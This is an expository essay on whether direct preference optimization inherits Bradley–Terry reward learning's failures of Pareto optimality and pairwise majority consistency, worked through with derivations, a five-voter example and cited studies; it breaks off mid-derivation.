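# Does direct preference optimization inherit the Pareto and majority failures of Bradley–Terry reward learning?

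## The Bradley–Terry model and the two voting axioms

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. It is a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a numerical score, to the judgments. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. The first stage usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analyzing paired comparisons.

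People disagree about responses, but a reward model gives each response a single score, so fitting the model amounts to holding a vote. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and it proposes axioms, or conditions that a sensible voting method should meet. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, asked which of these axioms hold for rankings learned from pairwise data. They and later researchers proved that Bradley–Terry scores fail some of them, and that in certain settings a response can score higher than one that every voter prefers to it. DPO trains no separate reward model, so these proofs do not directly cover it, and whether they carry over depends on what they assume.

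### From comparisons to scores

Annotators compare two responses at a time from a finite set of possible responses to one prompt and pick the better one. P_ij is the share of people who prefer response i to response j, so P_ij + P_ji = 1. The preference matrix contains all these shares, but not who chose each response or why.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't available to the reward model. In its example, a company asks its customers to rate a college-admissions chatbot. Some of the comparisons are about whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read something else, so the grant loses most of its comparisons and training teaches the chatbot to mention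 it less. The reward model has no data showing that the few people who wanted the information needed it badly.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response i a score r_i and predicts that i beats j with probability σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. To fit the scores, one minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss:

L(r) = −Σ_(i<j) [ P_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + P_ji log σ(r_j − r_i) ]

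The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the choices that people made. It depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it.

With two responses the fit is exact: the difference in scores settles at log(P_ij/P_ji). With three or more it usually cannot be exact, because three responses have three shares and only two independent score differences. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows what the compromise looks like. For every response i,

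Σ_(j≠i) σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_(j≠i) P_ij

The fitted Bradley–Terry model may mispredict any individual pair, but its predicted wins for a response, summed over all opponents, must equal the response's actual wins. Most of the results below follow from this equation.

A finite solution does not always exist. If one response never loses, raising its score always lowers the loss, so the score grows without limit. More generally, Noothigattu and colleagues state that a connected set of comparisons has a finite solution if and only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other.

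Five voters make a convenient test case. Three of them rank the responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. The preference matrix, with each response's average share of wins in the last column, is:

| | against A | against B | against C | win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

All five voters prefer B to C, but a finite fit still exists because some voters prefer C to A and some prefer A to B. With A's score fixed at 0, the equations give B about 0.305 and C about −1.241. (The calculations for these five voters are elementary and come from none of the papers named here.) The fitted model predicts that A beats B 42 percent of the time, but the true share is 60 percent. It overestimates A's share against C (78 percent) and underestimates B's share against C (82 percent). A's two errors cancel, as the equation requires,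 and B gets the highest score even though it loses to A by three votes to two.

### From scores to a policy

In the second stage of RLHF the scores stay fixed and the language model changes. A policy π is a probability for each response to the prompt. The reference model, π_ref, is the model from which training starts. The second stage looks for the policy that maximizes

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

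The first sum is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model and is zero only when the two are identical. The objective penalizes this movement because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was fitted to, and a policy trained only to maximize the score soon produces other kinds of responses. The temperature β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

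If the policy is unrestricted, meaning that it can give the responses any probabilities that sum to one, the solution has a closed form. Setting the derivative to zero under that constraint gives π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). If the reference model in the five-voter case gives all three responses equal probability, then at β = 1 the trained policy produces B about 51 percent of the time, A about 38 percent and C about 11 percent. At β = 0.1, where the penalty is weaker, B's share rises to about 95 percent, even though its lead in score is small and goes against the majority.

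Taking logarithms of this formula gives β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) + a constant, so the policy and the reference model determine the scores up to that constant. DPO uses this to skip the reward model, putting the left-hand side, the implicit reward, directly into the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency

The two axioms concern only the ranking that the scores produce, not the size of the gaps between scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) states them for voters who each rank all the responses.

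Pareto optimality (PO): if every voter prefers i to j, so that P_ij = 1, then the result must rank i above j.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires that if one ranking places i above j exactly when P_ij > 1/2, for every pair, then the result is that ranking.

If everyone prefers i to j, a rule that ranks j higher serves none of the people it claims to represent. Ge and colleagues point out that every standard voting method satisfies PO when it can output any ranking, which is why a failure is surprising. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) concede that thousands of annotators are unlikely to be unanimous, so PO rarely applies to them. They instead treat written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters. With so few voters, unanimity is more common, and PO requires that a response that is more helpful,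 more honest and more harmless than another get the higher reward.

PMC is more contestable. It applies only when the majority preferences form a single ranking, which the rule must then respect. If majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it requires nothing. Noothigattu and colleagues describe PMC as a minimal majoritarian requirement, but they do not regard a violation as a pathology. The five-voter example shows why one might agree with them. PMC requires the majority ranking, A, B, C. But two of the five voters put A last and nobody puts B last, so someone who wants a response that few people dislike has a reason to choose B. Bradley–Terry ranks B, A, C, which satisfies PO because B is above C, but violates PMC.

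### Unrestricted scores and scores from features

So far, each response has had its own score, which can be set independently of the others. Theorists call such scores unrestricted. Real reward models have to score responses they weren't trained on, so they compute the score from features, a list of numbers x_i that describes response i. In the simplest version the score is linear, r_i = ⟨θ, x_i⟩, and training adjusts only the weights θ. For a language model, the features would be its frozen internal representation of the text, and θ would be the weights of a single linear layer on top.

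Features rule out some rankings. Suppose the only feature is length and the three responses have 100, 200 and 300 words. A linear score can put the longest or the shortest first, but never the middle one, even if everybody likes it best. More features loosen the constraint. Hollender and Kraiczy note that when three responses do not lie on one straight line in feature space, a linear score can reproduce any score differences between them, so the five-voter example comes out the same with two suitable features as with unrestricted scores. The constraint becomes a problem when there are many more responses than features. The first thing to check in any theorem about reward models is therefore whether it allows unrestricted scores or assumes features.

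### What is proven for explicit reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, all pairs compared equally often and no restrictions on the scores, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by win rate, the average share of wins against the others. They prove this by contradiction, but a shorter proof starts from the equation that sets each response's predicted wins equal to its actual wins. Add σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides, as if each response also played one drawn match against itself. The left side becomes S(r_i), where S(x) = Σ_j σ(x − r_j) is the same increasing function for every response, so one response has a higher score than another if and only if it has more actual wins. Their win rate, unlike the one defined above, includes the drawn match, which gives A, B and C the values 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30 and leaves the order unchanged.

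An option's win rate is its Borda count divided by the maximum possible score. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, describes the Borda count, in which a voter's top choice among m options gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The five voters give A 6 points, B 7 and C 2, and dividing by the maximum of 10 gives their win rates.

If every voter prefers i to j, then any voter who ranks j above a third response k also ranks i above k. So i does at least as well as j against every other opponent and wins their direct match, which gives it a higher win rate, and PO holds. PMC fails because win rate depends on the size of each victory, and B's 5–0 win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Without C, Bradley–Terry ranks A above B by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Adding C, which all five voters rank below B, reverses that order even though no voter's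 preference between A and B changes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a simulation. Their alternatives are the numbers a from 0 to 1. Below 0.8 everyone values a at a. From 0.8 upwards half the population values it at 2a and the other half at nothing. The average value keeps rising through 0.8, while the win rate, by direct calculation from these definitions, drops there from about 0.9 to about 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the win rate, including the drop. A second experiment used real comparisons, half of which annotators had labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The test was how often each reward model scored a jailbroken response, one in which the chatbot had been tricked into complying with a harmful request, above a safe one. The rate was 52.4 percent for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 3.7 percent for the harmlessness half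 and 25.1 percent for the two together. This is consistent with a vote between two criteria, but many other ways of averaging would also give an intermediate rate, so the simulation is better evidence for the theorem. The voting interpretation has since become common. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, extends it to methods that train no reward model, describing every such objective as implicitly defining a collective decision rule.

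Noothigattu and colleagues had reached the same two verdicts three years earlier, for unrestricted scores but without assuming that all pairs are compared equally often. They first discard the obvious version of PO, on which i should score at least as high as j whenever i has beaten j and never lost to it. Suppose a beats b 100 times, b beats c once, c beats a once, and there are no other comparisons. The obvious version would force all three scores to be equal, although the data plainly favor a over b. Their condition looks at the other opponents as well. Writing #{a ≻ b} for the number of times a beat b, it requires that #{a ≻ b} > #{b ≻ a} and that, for every other response x,

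#{a ≻ x} > #{b ≻ x} and #{x ≻ a} < #{x ≻ b}.

When the data meet this condition, the fitted score of a is at least that of b. If b had the higher score, swapping the two scores would make the data more likely, so the original scores could not have been the best fit. In a large pool of annotators who all value a above b but choose with some noise, the condition holds with high probability once each has made enough comparisons. It narrowly fails for five voters who choose without noise, because B and C each beat A twice and the condition requires a strict inequality. The swap argument still works, because a tie against a third response does not affect it as long as the direct comparison is strict, so B still scores above C. The published condition is therefore sufficient for PO but somewhat stronger than necessary.

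Noothigattu and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry and a wide family of similar models can violate PMC. In their example, a beats b by 3 to 2 and c by 3 to 2, while b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority order is a, b, c, but the fitted scores are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c, which puts b first. These scores are very close to those of the five voters. Ge and colleagues remark that this result depends strongly on unequal numbers of comparisons. The example does have unequal numbers, but the five voters compare every pair equally often and still produce the failure. When Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three majority shares uniformly between one half and one, Bradley–Terry violated PMC in 16.6 percent of the datasets. If every pair carries equal weight, a short volume calculation on the win rates gives an exact figure of one sixth, which agrees with their estimate. Uniformly random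 shares are a poor guide to how annotators actually disagree.

With linear features, Bradley–Terry can fail PO too. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that fits linear scores by minimizing a loss from a broad convex class, which includes Bradley–Terry's, fails both axioms on some set of voters. Their counterexample has six responses described by two features. Each voter ranks responses by a linear score, and a linear score could also have produced the majority ranking that the rule misses. The failure occurs even when every voter supplies a complete ranking, so more data would not fix it. Ge and colleagues also construct a different voting rule that works with linear scores and satisfies both axioms, so linear features do not make the failure unavoidable. Richer reward models do not by themselves remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that PO and PMC can still fail when the score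 is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, and that PO can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They also show that PO holds for linear scores under idealized data, in which the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point evenly in every direction, though PMC can still fail.

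## The view that DPO inherits the failures because its loss is the same

Those theorems are about scores, but DPO produces a policy. The simplest reason to expect them to apply to DPO anyway is that DPO minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss with the variables renamed, which does not change where the minimum is. For an unrestricted policy, this argument amounts to a proof. But it carries over Bradley–Terry's good results as well as its bad ones, and with unrestricted scores Bradley–Terry fails only one of the two axioms.

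### From the penalized objective to the DPO loss

DPO comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who derived it from the second stage of RLHF. A few lines prove the closed form for that stage's optimum. Let Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), and let π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Then r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and putting this into the penalized objective reduces it to

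β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y)/π*(y) )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum.

The constant that separates the implicit reward from the score is therefore β log Z. Z sums over every possible response and is far too expensive to compute for a language model, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only differences between scores, so the constant cancels. With h_i = β log(π(i)/π_ref(i)) for the implicit reward, what remains is the DPO loss:

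L_DPO(π) = −Σ_(i<j) [ P_ij log σ(h_i − h_j) + P_ji log σ(h_j − h_i) ]

In practice, the data are a list of winner–loser pairs, and training adjusts the language model directly to minimize the average of −log σ(h_winner − h_loser) over the list.

Rafailov and colleagues justify this loss by assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true scores. Under that assumption, P_ij exceeds one half exactly when i has the higher true score, so a method that recovers the true scores satisfies both axioms. But the substitution doesn't need the assumption, and people run DPO on whatever comparisons they have. The five voters from the previous section, for example, do not fit the model.

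### A one-to-one change of variables

Unlike a reward model's scores, a policy's probabilities must sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues show that this constraint does not change the minimum of the loss, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. Call two sets of scores equivalent if they differ by a constant for each prompt. Each class of equivalent scores contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), which corresponds to exactly one policy. The sum-to-one constraint therefore only fixes the constant for each prompt.

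For the five voters, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 0.126, 0.431 and −1.115. These are the Bradley–Terry scores from the previous section, each raised by 0.126.

The lowest DPO loss over all policies with positive probabilities therefore equals the lowest Bradley–Terry loss over all scores. RLHF finds the scores that minimize this loss in its first stage and converts them to π* in its second, while DPO finds π* in one step. If both use the same comparisons, reference model and β, and both reach their exact optimum, they produce the same policy.

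### The ranking by weighted win rate

To find how this shared optimum orders the responses, suppose that each comparison consists of two independent draws from a distribution μ, so that the pair (i, j) appears in proportion to μ_i·μ_j. In the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, both responses come from the reference model, so μ = π_ref. In a reused public dataset, μ is whatever distribution its makers used.

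The gradient of the DPO loss has a simple reading. Each comparison raises the winner's implicit reward and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability that the current policy gives to the opposite result. A surprising result causes a large adjustment, and an expected one hardly any. Take response i against response j, and write s for the predicted probability σ(r_i − r_j). A share P_ij of their comparisons pushes i up by 1 − s, and the remaining 1 − P_ij pushes it down by s. The net push is P_ij(1 − s) − (1 − P_ij)s = P_ij − s. At the minimum the pushes on each response cancel, so for every i

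Σ_j μ_j P_ij = Σ_j μ_j σ(r_i − r_j)

The sums include j = i, which adds μ_i/2 to both sides. When all the μ are equal, the equation is the one from the previous section, in which predicted wins equal actual wins.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove this condition for DPO with any preference matrix. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They also show that the loss is strictly convex once the constant is fixed, so it has at most one minimizer. Their claim that a minimizer always exists is slightly too strong, because a response that wins every comparison has no finite best score.

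Call the left side W_i, the weighted win rate of i. As in the previous section, the right side is the same increasing function of the score for every response. So r_i > r_k exactly when W_i > W_k, which means DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by weighted win rate. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues published this result for DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), adapting Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem on reward models. They call W_i the "normalized Borda count", the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers i to a randomly sampled alternative.

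The average has to include each response's drawn match against itself. This matters more here than it did with equal sampling, because without that match a heavily sampled response and a rare one can be ranked in the wrong order.

Shirali and colleagues add that identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, uses the weighted win rate itself as the reward. Given the same μ, the two methods must therefore rank the responses identically and can differ only in the gaps between their rewards. IPO's solution has a closed form, so researchers have proved more about it. Chen and colleagues show that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO match the majority order for every preference matrix. Because the two methods share a ranking, this result should also hold for DPO's implicit reward, and the next derivation confirms it.

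### What follows for the two axioms

The proofs in this part are short derivations from the equation above and come from none of the papers.

Pareto optimality holds. Suppose that every voter has a full ranking and puts i above k. As in the case of equal sampling, i then does at least as well as k against every third response. Against i itself, i draws (1/2) and k loses (0). Against k, i wins (1) and k draws (1/2). Adding these up with their weights gives

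W_i − W_k ≥ (μ_i + μ_k)/2

which is positive whenever either response ever appears in the data. So i gets the higher implicit reward for any independent sampling, however lopsided.

The same is true of voters who choose with some noise. If each voter follows their own Bradley–Terry model and scores i above k, then each is more likely to pick i than k against any given opponent, and W_i again exceeds W_k. The proof does require each voter's preferences to be consistent. With enough other responses in the pool, voters with cyclic preferences could all prefer i to k and still give k the higher win rate.

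Pairwise majority consistency can fail, and no choice of sampling distribution prevents it. Let a share 1/2 + ε of the voters rank the responses A, B, C, and let the rest rank them B, C, A. The majority order is A, B, C. Working out the win rates gives

W_A − W_B = (1 − μ_C)·ε − μ_C·(1/2 − ε) = ε − μ_C/2

so DPO puts B above A exactly when μ_C > 2ε. However rarely C turns up in the data, some majority for A is narrow enough to be overturned.

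The five voters are the case ε = 0.1, and with equal sampling μ_C is one third, well above the threshold of 0.2. The scores follow from a single equation. Fix A's score at 0 and let s = σ(r_B) be the predicted probability that B beats A. The condition for A then makes the predicted probability that A beats C equal to s + 0.2, and the condition for B makes the probability that B beats C equal to 1.4 − s. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply along the chain from B through A to C, so these three numbers have to satisfy

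s³ − 1.7s² + 1.62s − 0.56 = 0

The left side increases with s, from negative at s = 0.5 to positive at s = 0.6, so the only root is s ≈ 0.576. B's score is therefore log(0.576/0.424) ≈ 0.305, and C's is about −1.24.

The loss is lowest with B above A, although a 60 percent majority prefers A. The minimum is 1.679, compared with 1.694 when A and B must have equal scores. Moving from equal scores to the optimum raises the loss on the pair of A and B by 0.042, but lowers it by 0.027 on A and C and by 0.030 on B and C. Because the loss is convex, every policy that gives A an implicit reward at least as high as B's has a loss of at least 1.694.

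The difference of 0.015 is small, but stopping training early does not avoid the failure here. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and every predicted probability is one half, so the pushes on A, B and C are proportional to 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6. If the policy has a separate parameter for each response, B is ahead of A after the first small step.

So the argument from the shared loss implies that DPO, like a Bradley–Terry reward model with unrestricted scores, satisfies PO but not PMC. Ge and colleagues' theorem that PO can also fail assumes scores that are linear in a set of features, so a change of variables cannot extend it to a policy without that constraint.

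### What Shirali and colleagues add

Shirali and colleagues argue that DPO should produce a single policy that maximizes the average reward across user types, which is a different standard from the Pareto and majority axioms. In their model, each type has its own rewards and makes its own Bradley–Terry choices. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant. They prove that for the combined ranking not to depend on those arbitrary constants, the combined reward must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards, and the natural choice is to weight each person equally. Requiring a weighted sum rules out, for example, maximizing the reward of the worst-off type.

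DPO does not maximize this average, and one of their examples shows how it departs from it. Two equally common types score three responses:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When y1 and y2 are equally common in the data, raising the sampling share of y3 from 2 to 4 percent makes DPO rank y1 first instead of y2. Unlimited data would not help, because the ranking depends on each response's share of the data, not the number of comparisons.

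The example is also a majority failure, though Shirali and colleagues do not present it as one. Their rewards imply that y2 beats y1 with 50.2 percent, y1 beats y3 with 57.5 percent, and y2 beats y3 with 52.0 percent. The majority order is therefore y2, y1, y3, but DPO reverses the narrow majority for y2 over y1 once y3 makes up more than about 3.7 percent of the samples.

In another of their examples, DPO seems to fail by their standard but succeed by majority rule. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short have the highest average reward (4/3 each, against 1 for medium), yet DPO ranks medium first, which they call "mediocrity promotion". But by the same kind of calculation, medium wins about 50.3 percent of comparisons with each of the others. Two of the three types prefer medium to long, and two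 prefer it to short.

Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to see whether such cases occur outside constructed examples. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. From the answers, the researchers estimated a reward for each option in each of three political groups. The weighted win rate under equal sampling ranked "not too likely" first, although no group put it first. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, a change in the sampling distribution could alter the win-rate ranking in 306 questions, or 20 percent, and the top option in 136. These results come from estimated rewards, and no model was trained on the survey questions.

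They did train policies in a small artificial setting with 40 prompts, 40 responses, three user types and simulated Bradley–Terry annotators. Responses that suited one of the two outer types had the highest average reward. DPO instead preferred responses between the two outer types, and its ordering largely followed the weighted win rate. This is the most direct check of the theorem, since the setting nearly satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

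Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss can recover the average reward from the same data if the comparisons are anonymous. In one proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by a number γ greater than 1, and add indifferent people until the original population makes up only 1/γ of the total. This leaves the average reward unchanged. But as γ grows, nearly all of the comparisons come from people who choose at random, and the data look the same whatever the original average was.

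This result covers only the average reward, so it does not show that DPO's failures are unavoidable. PO and PMC are conditions on the preference matrix, which can be learned from unlimited comparisons. Ranking responses by how many others they beat by majority would satisfy PMC using the same data as DPO. DPO's majority failure therefore comes from the Bradley–Terry loss.

Knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person is enough to estimate how much people disagree, and that estimate can be used to partly correct DPO's loss. If every type labels every pair, an exact method keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Under Bradley–Terry choices, the probability that a unanimous vote goes to i instead of j is σ of the sum of the types' reward differences, which is the average difference times the number of types. Running DPO on these pairs, with the implicit reward multiplied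 by the number of types, therefore recovers the policy that is best for the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind that recovers the right policy must also discard every disagreement. None of this fixes the PMC failure, because an average can also go against the majority when a minority cares a great deal.

### Where the claim is only an assertion

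*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as a voting rule without proving that it is one. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry scores produce the Borda ranking, and concludes that RLHF without the penalty for leaving the reference model always picks the response with the highest Borda score. It lists this rule as Pareto efficient. Its only sentence on DPO is a remark about the objective, which says that DPO "generalizes this" by adding the penalty. With this penalty, which ordinary RLHF also has, the policy spreads its probability over many responses, giving more to those that the reference model already favors. The paper's entry for Pareto efficiency therefore does not apply to DPO's output probabilities without a further argument.

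*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats DPO as implicit reward modeling and calls it a "natural arena" for concepts from tournament theory. It names three: the Condorcet winner, which beats every other option by majority; Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins; and maximal lotteries, which choose a random mixture of options that no other option beats on average. This is a suggestion for new methods, not a description of what DPO already does. For the five voters, all three would pick A, but DPO gives the highest implicit reward to B.

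### What the argument takes for granted

The equivalence concerns exact optima, and published experiments indicate that real training runs do not reach them. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF's second stage. On summaries of Reddit posts, with both methods starting from the same model, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, and PPO's 57 percent. On news articles, which neither had trained on, the figures were 36 and 26 percent. If both methods had found the exact optimum of the same problem, their results would not have differed systematically. In a separate test on movie reviews, DPO achieved more reward than PPO for the same distance from the reference model, even when PPO had the true reward function. This suggests that RLHF falls short of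 its optimum at least partly because of the reinforcement learning stage.

The argument also assumes an unrestricted policy. An experiment by Shirali and colleagues bears on this assumption, though they ran it for a different purpose. They relabeled a public set of chatbot conversations to represent three user types with different preferences about length, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on comparisons labeled by a randomly chosen type, once as an ordinary reward model and once with DPO. On test pairs, the reward model's ranking agreed with the true average reward 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for DPO's implicit reward. Training on unanimous labels raised the figures to 93.9 and 71.7 percent, so the gap stayed at 22.2 percentage points.

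If two rankings' agreement with the same target differs by 22 points, they must disagree with each other on at least 22 percent of the pairs. So the implicit reward in this experiment was clearly not the Bradley–Terry reward, though the base model was the same and both losses were the same function of the scores. Incomplete optimization may be part of the reason. But an unrestricted policy has separate probabilities for every prompt, so it could not learn about one prompt from comparisons on another. Both models could generalize to new prompts only through parameters that all prompts share, and the change of variables does not guarantee that the two rewards match when parameters are shared.

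## The view that the policy's probabilities should be judged, not the implicit reward

So far the axioms have been conditions on DPO's implicit reward, which measures how much training has changed a response's probability relative to the reference model. Users see only the responses the policy produces, so one can reasonably ask that the axioms hold for the policy's probabilities instead. Pareto optimality (PO) then requires the policy to produce i more often than j whenever every voter prefers i to j. Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires its probabilities to follow the majority ranking, if there is one. The policy sometimes satisfies an axiom that the implicit reward violates, and sometimes the reverse.

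### How the reference model enters the final odds

At the exact optimum, an unrestricted policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(i)·exp(r_i/β). Dividing the formula for i by the formula for j and taking logarithms gives

log(π(i)/π(j)) = log(π_ref(i)/π_ref(j)) + (r_i − r_j)/β

The first term on the right is the log-odds under the reference model, and the second is what training adds. So the policy ranks responses by r_i + β log π_ref(i), the learned score plus a bonus that doesn't depend on the votes.

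Suppose that i has the higher score but the reference model makes j more likely, by a factor ρ. The policy produces j more often than i when log ρ is larger than (r_i − r_j)/β, which means when

β > (r_i − r_j)/log ρ

When β is below this threshold, the learned gap determines the order of the two responses, and above it the reference model does. If the reference model gives all responses the same probability, there is no threshold, and the policy ranks responses in the same order as the implicit reward at every β.

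The five voters from the earlier sections show both effects. The numbers in this part are calculated from the formula, not taken from the papers. The voters' fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.305 for B and −1.241 for C if every pair appears equally often in the data regardless of the reference model, as can happen when developers reuse a public dataset.

With a uniform reference model, the policy repeats the PMC failure, and lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the odds of B over A from 1.36 to about 21. The score gap between B and A is 0.305, so if the reference model makes A twice as likely as B, the policy produces A more often than B, as the majority prefers, whenever β exceeds 0.305/log 2 ≈ 0.44. But suppose the reference model also makes C ten times as likely as B. The score gap between B and C is 1.546, so the policy produces C more often than B whenever β exceeds 1.546/log 10 ≈ 0.67, although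 all five voters prefer B.

One reference model can do both, with probabilities of 2/13 for A, 1/13 for B and 10/13 for C:

| β | A | B | C | policy's ranking | axioms violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% | ~0% | B, A, C | PMC |
| 0.5 | 43% | 39% | 18% | A, B, C | none |
| 0.7 | 38% | 29% | 32% | A, C, B | PO and PMC |
| 1 | 32% | 22% | 46% | C, A, B | PO and PMC |

For β between 0.44 and 0.67, the policy's ranking matches the majority's, but only because this reference model happens to favor A over B by a suitable amount. A reference model that favored B over A would widen B's lead at every β. The Pareto failures in the last two rows do not occur in the implicit reward.

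How easily can the reference model reverse a unanimous preference? The earlier proof of PO showed that i's weighted win rate exceeds k's by at least (μ_i + μ_k)/2, where μ is the distribution that the compared responses come from. The function σ never rises faster than a slope of 1/4, so a difference in win rate requires a difference in score at least four times as large. Hence

r_i − r_k ≥ 2(μ_i + μ_k)

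and the policy is certain to respect the unanimous preference if β log ρ is below the right-hand side. For the five voters the right-hand side is 4/3, but with many possible responses it is tiny. Take 1,000 equally common responses and two equally large camps of voters whose rankings are the reverse of each other, except that everyone puts i directly above k. Every other response splits the voters evenly against both i and k, and the learned gap between i and k is only about 0.004. At β = 0.1, a reference model that makes k just 5 percent more likely than i is enough to reverse a preference that every voter shares. The implicit reward satisfies PO here, but by a very small margin.

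A stricter reading of Pareto optimality would forbid the policy from ever producing C, since every voter prefers B. No policy trained with the Kullback–Leibler penalty meets that condition if the reference model gives C any probability. Chen, He and colleagues therefore state their axioms as conditions on the order of the probabilities. They do so for a uniform reference model and extend the results to other reference models by replacing each probability with its increase over the reference, which means judging the implicit reward again.

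### What the temperature does to a divided vote

Even with a uniform reference model, the policy's probabilities rarely match the vote. With two responses, the Bradley–Terry fit is exact, so if a share p of voters prefers the first, the policy's odds of giving that response are (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With a 60/40 split, the policy gives the first response 60 percent of the time at β = 1 and about 98 percent at β = 0.1, where the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. Above β = 1 the policy is more evenly divided than the voters, giving the first response 55 percent of the time at β = 2.

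*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β for both RLHF and DPO. A β in this range raises the voters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split among voters becomes 99.9999 percent for the more popular response.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which minority preferences nearly disappear from the output. They focus mainly on the reference model, showing that the penalty biases the policy even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With two responses and β = 1, the policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the reward model's. If 70 percent of people prefer the first response but the reference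 model produces the second nine times as often, the trained policy produces the first only 21 percent of the time. The policy therefore favors the minority's choice, although Bradley–Terry scores always rank the majority's choice higher when there are only two responses.

Xiao and colleagues tested how uneven reference models are in practice by drawing two responses to each prompt and computing the first one's share of their combined probability. Under their Llama-2-7B reference model, this share was mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's predictions for the same pairs were much more spread out. They suggest that length explains part of the unevenness, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are the word fragments a model generates one at a time) and shrinks quickly as the response gets longer.

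Their remedy replaces the Kullback–Leibler penalty with a reward for entropy, a measure of how varied the output is. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), so its odds for any two responses equal the odds the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Applied directly, this failed. Without a reference model to keep it near ordinary language, OPT-1.3B, the smaller of their two models, had a perplexity of over 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF (lower perplexity means more predictable text). A modified version keeps the penalty for responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability. It reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

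However, the remedy matches the policy to the reward model, not to the voters. In the five-voter example, a policy proportional to exp(r) still produces B most often. When there are three or more responses, a small β amplifies the one with the highest weighted win rate, even if a majority prefers another. Descriptions of collapse tend to say that it amplifies the majority view, which is only reliably correct for two responses.

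Slocum and colleagues separate the two jobs that the penalty does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a cross-entropy, which keeps the policy's responses likely under the reference model, minus an entropy, which keeps them varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight α and leaves β on the cross-entropy. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α)·exp(r(y)/α), and multiplying its log-odds by α gives

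α log(π(i)/π(j)) = β log(π_ref(i)/π_ref(j)) + r_i − r_j

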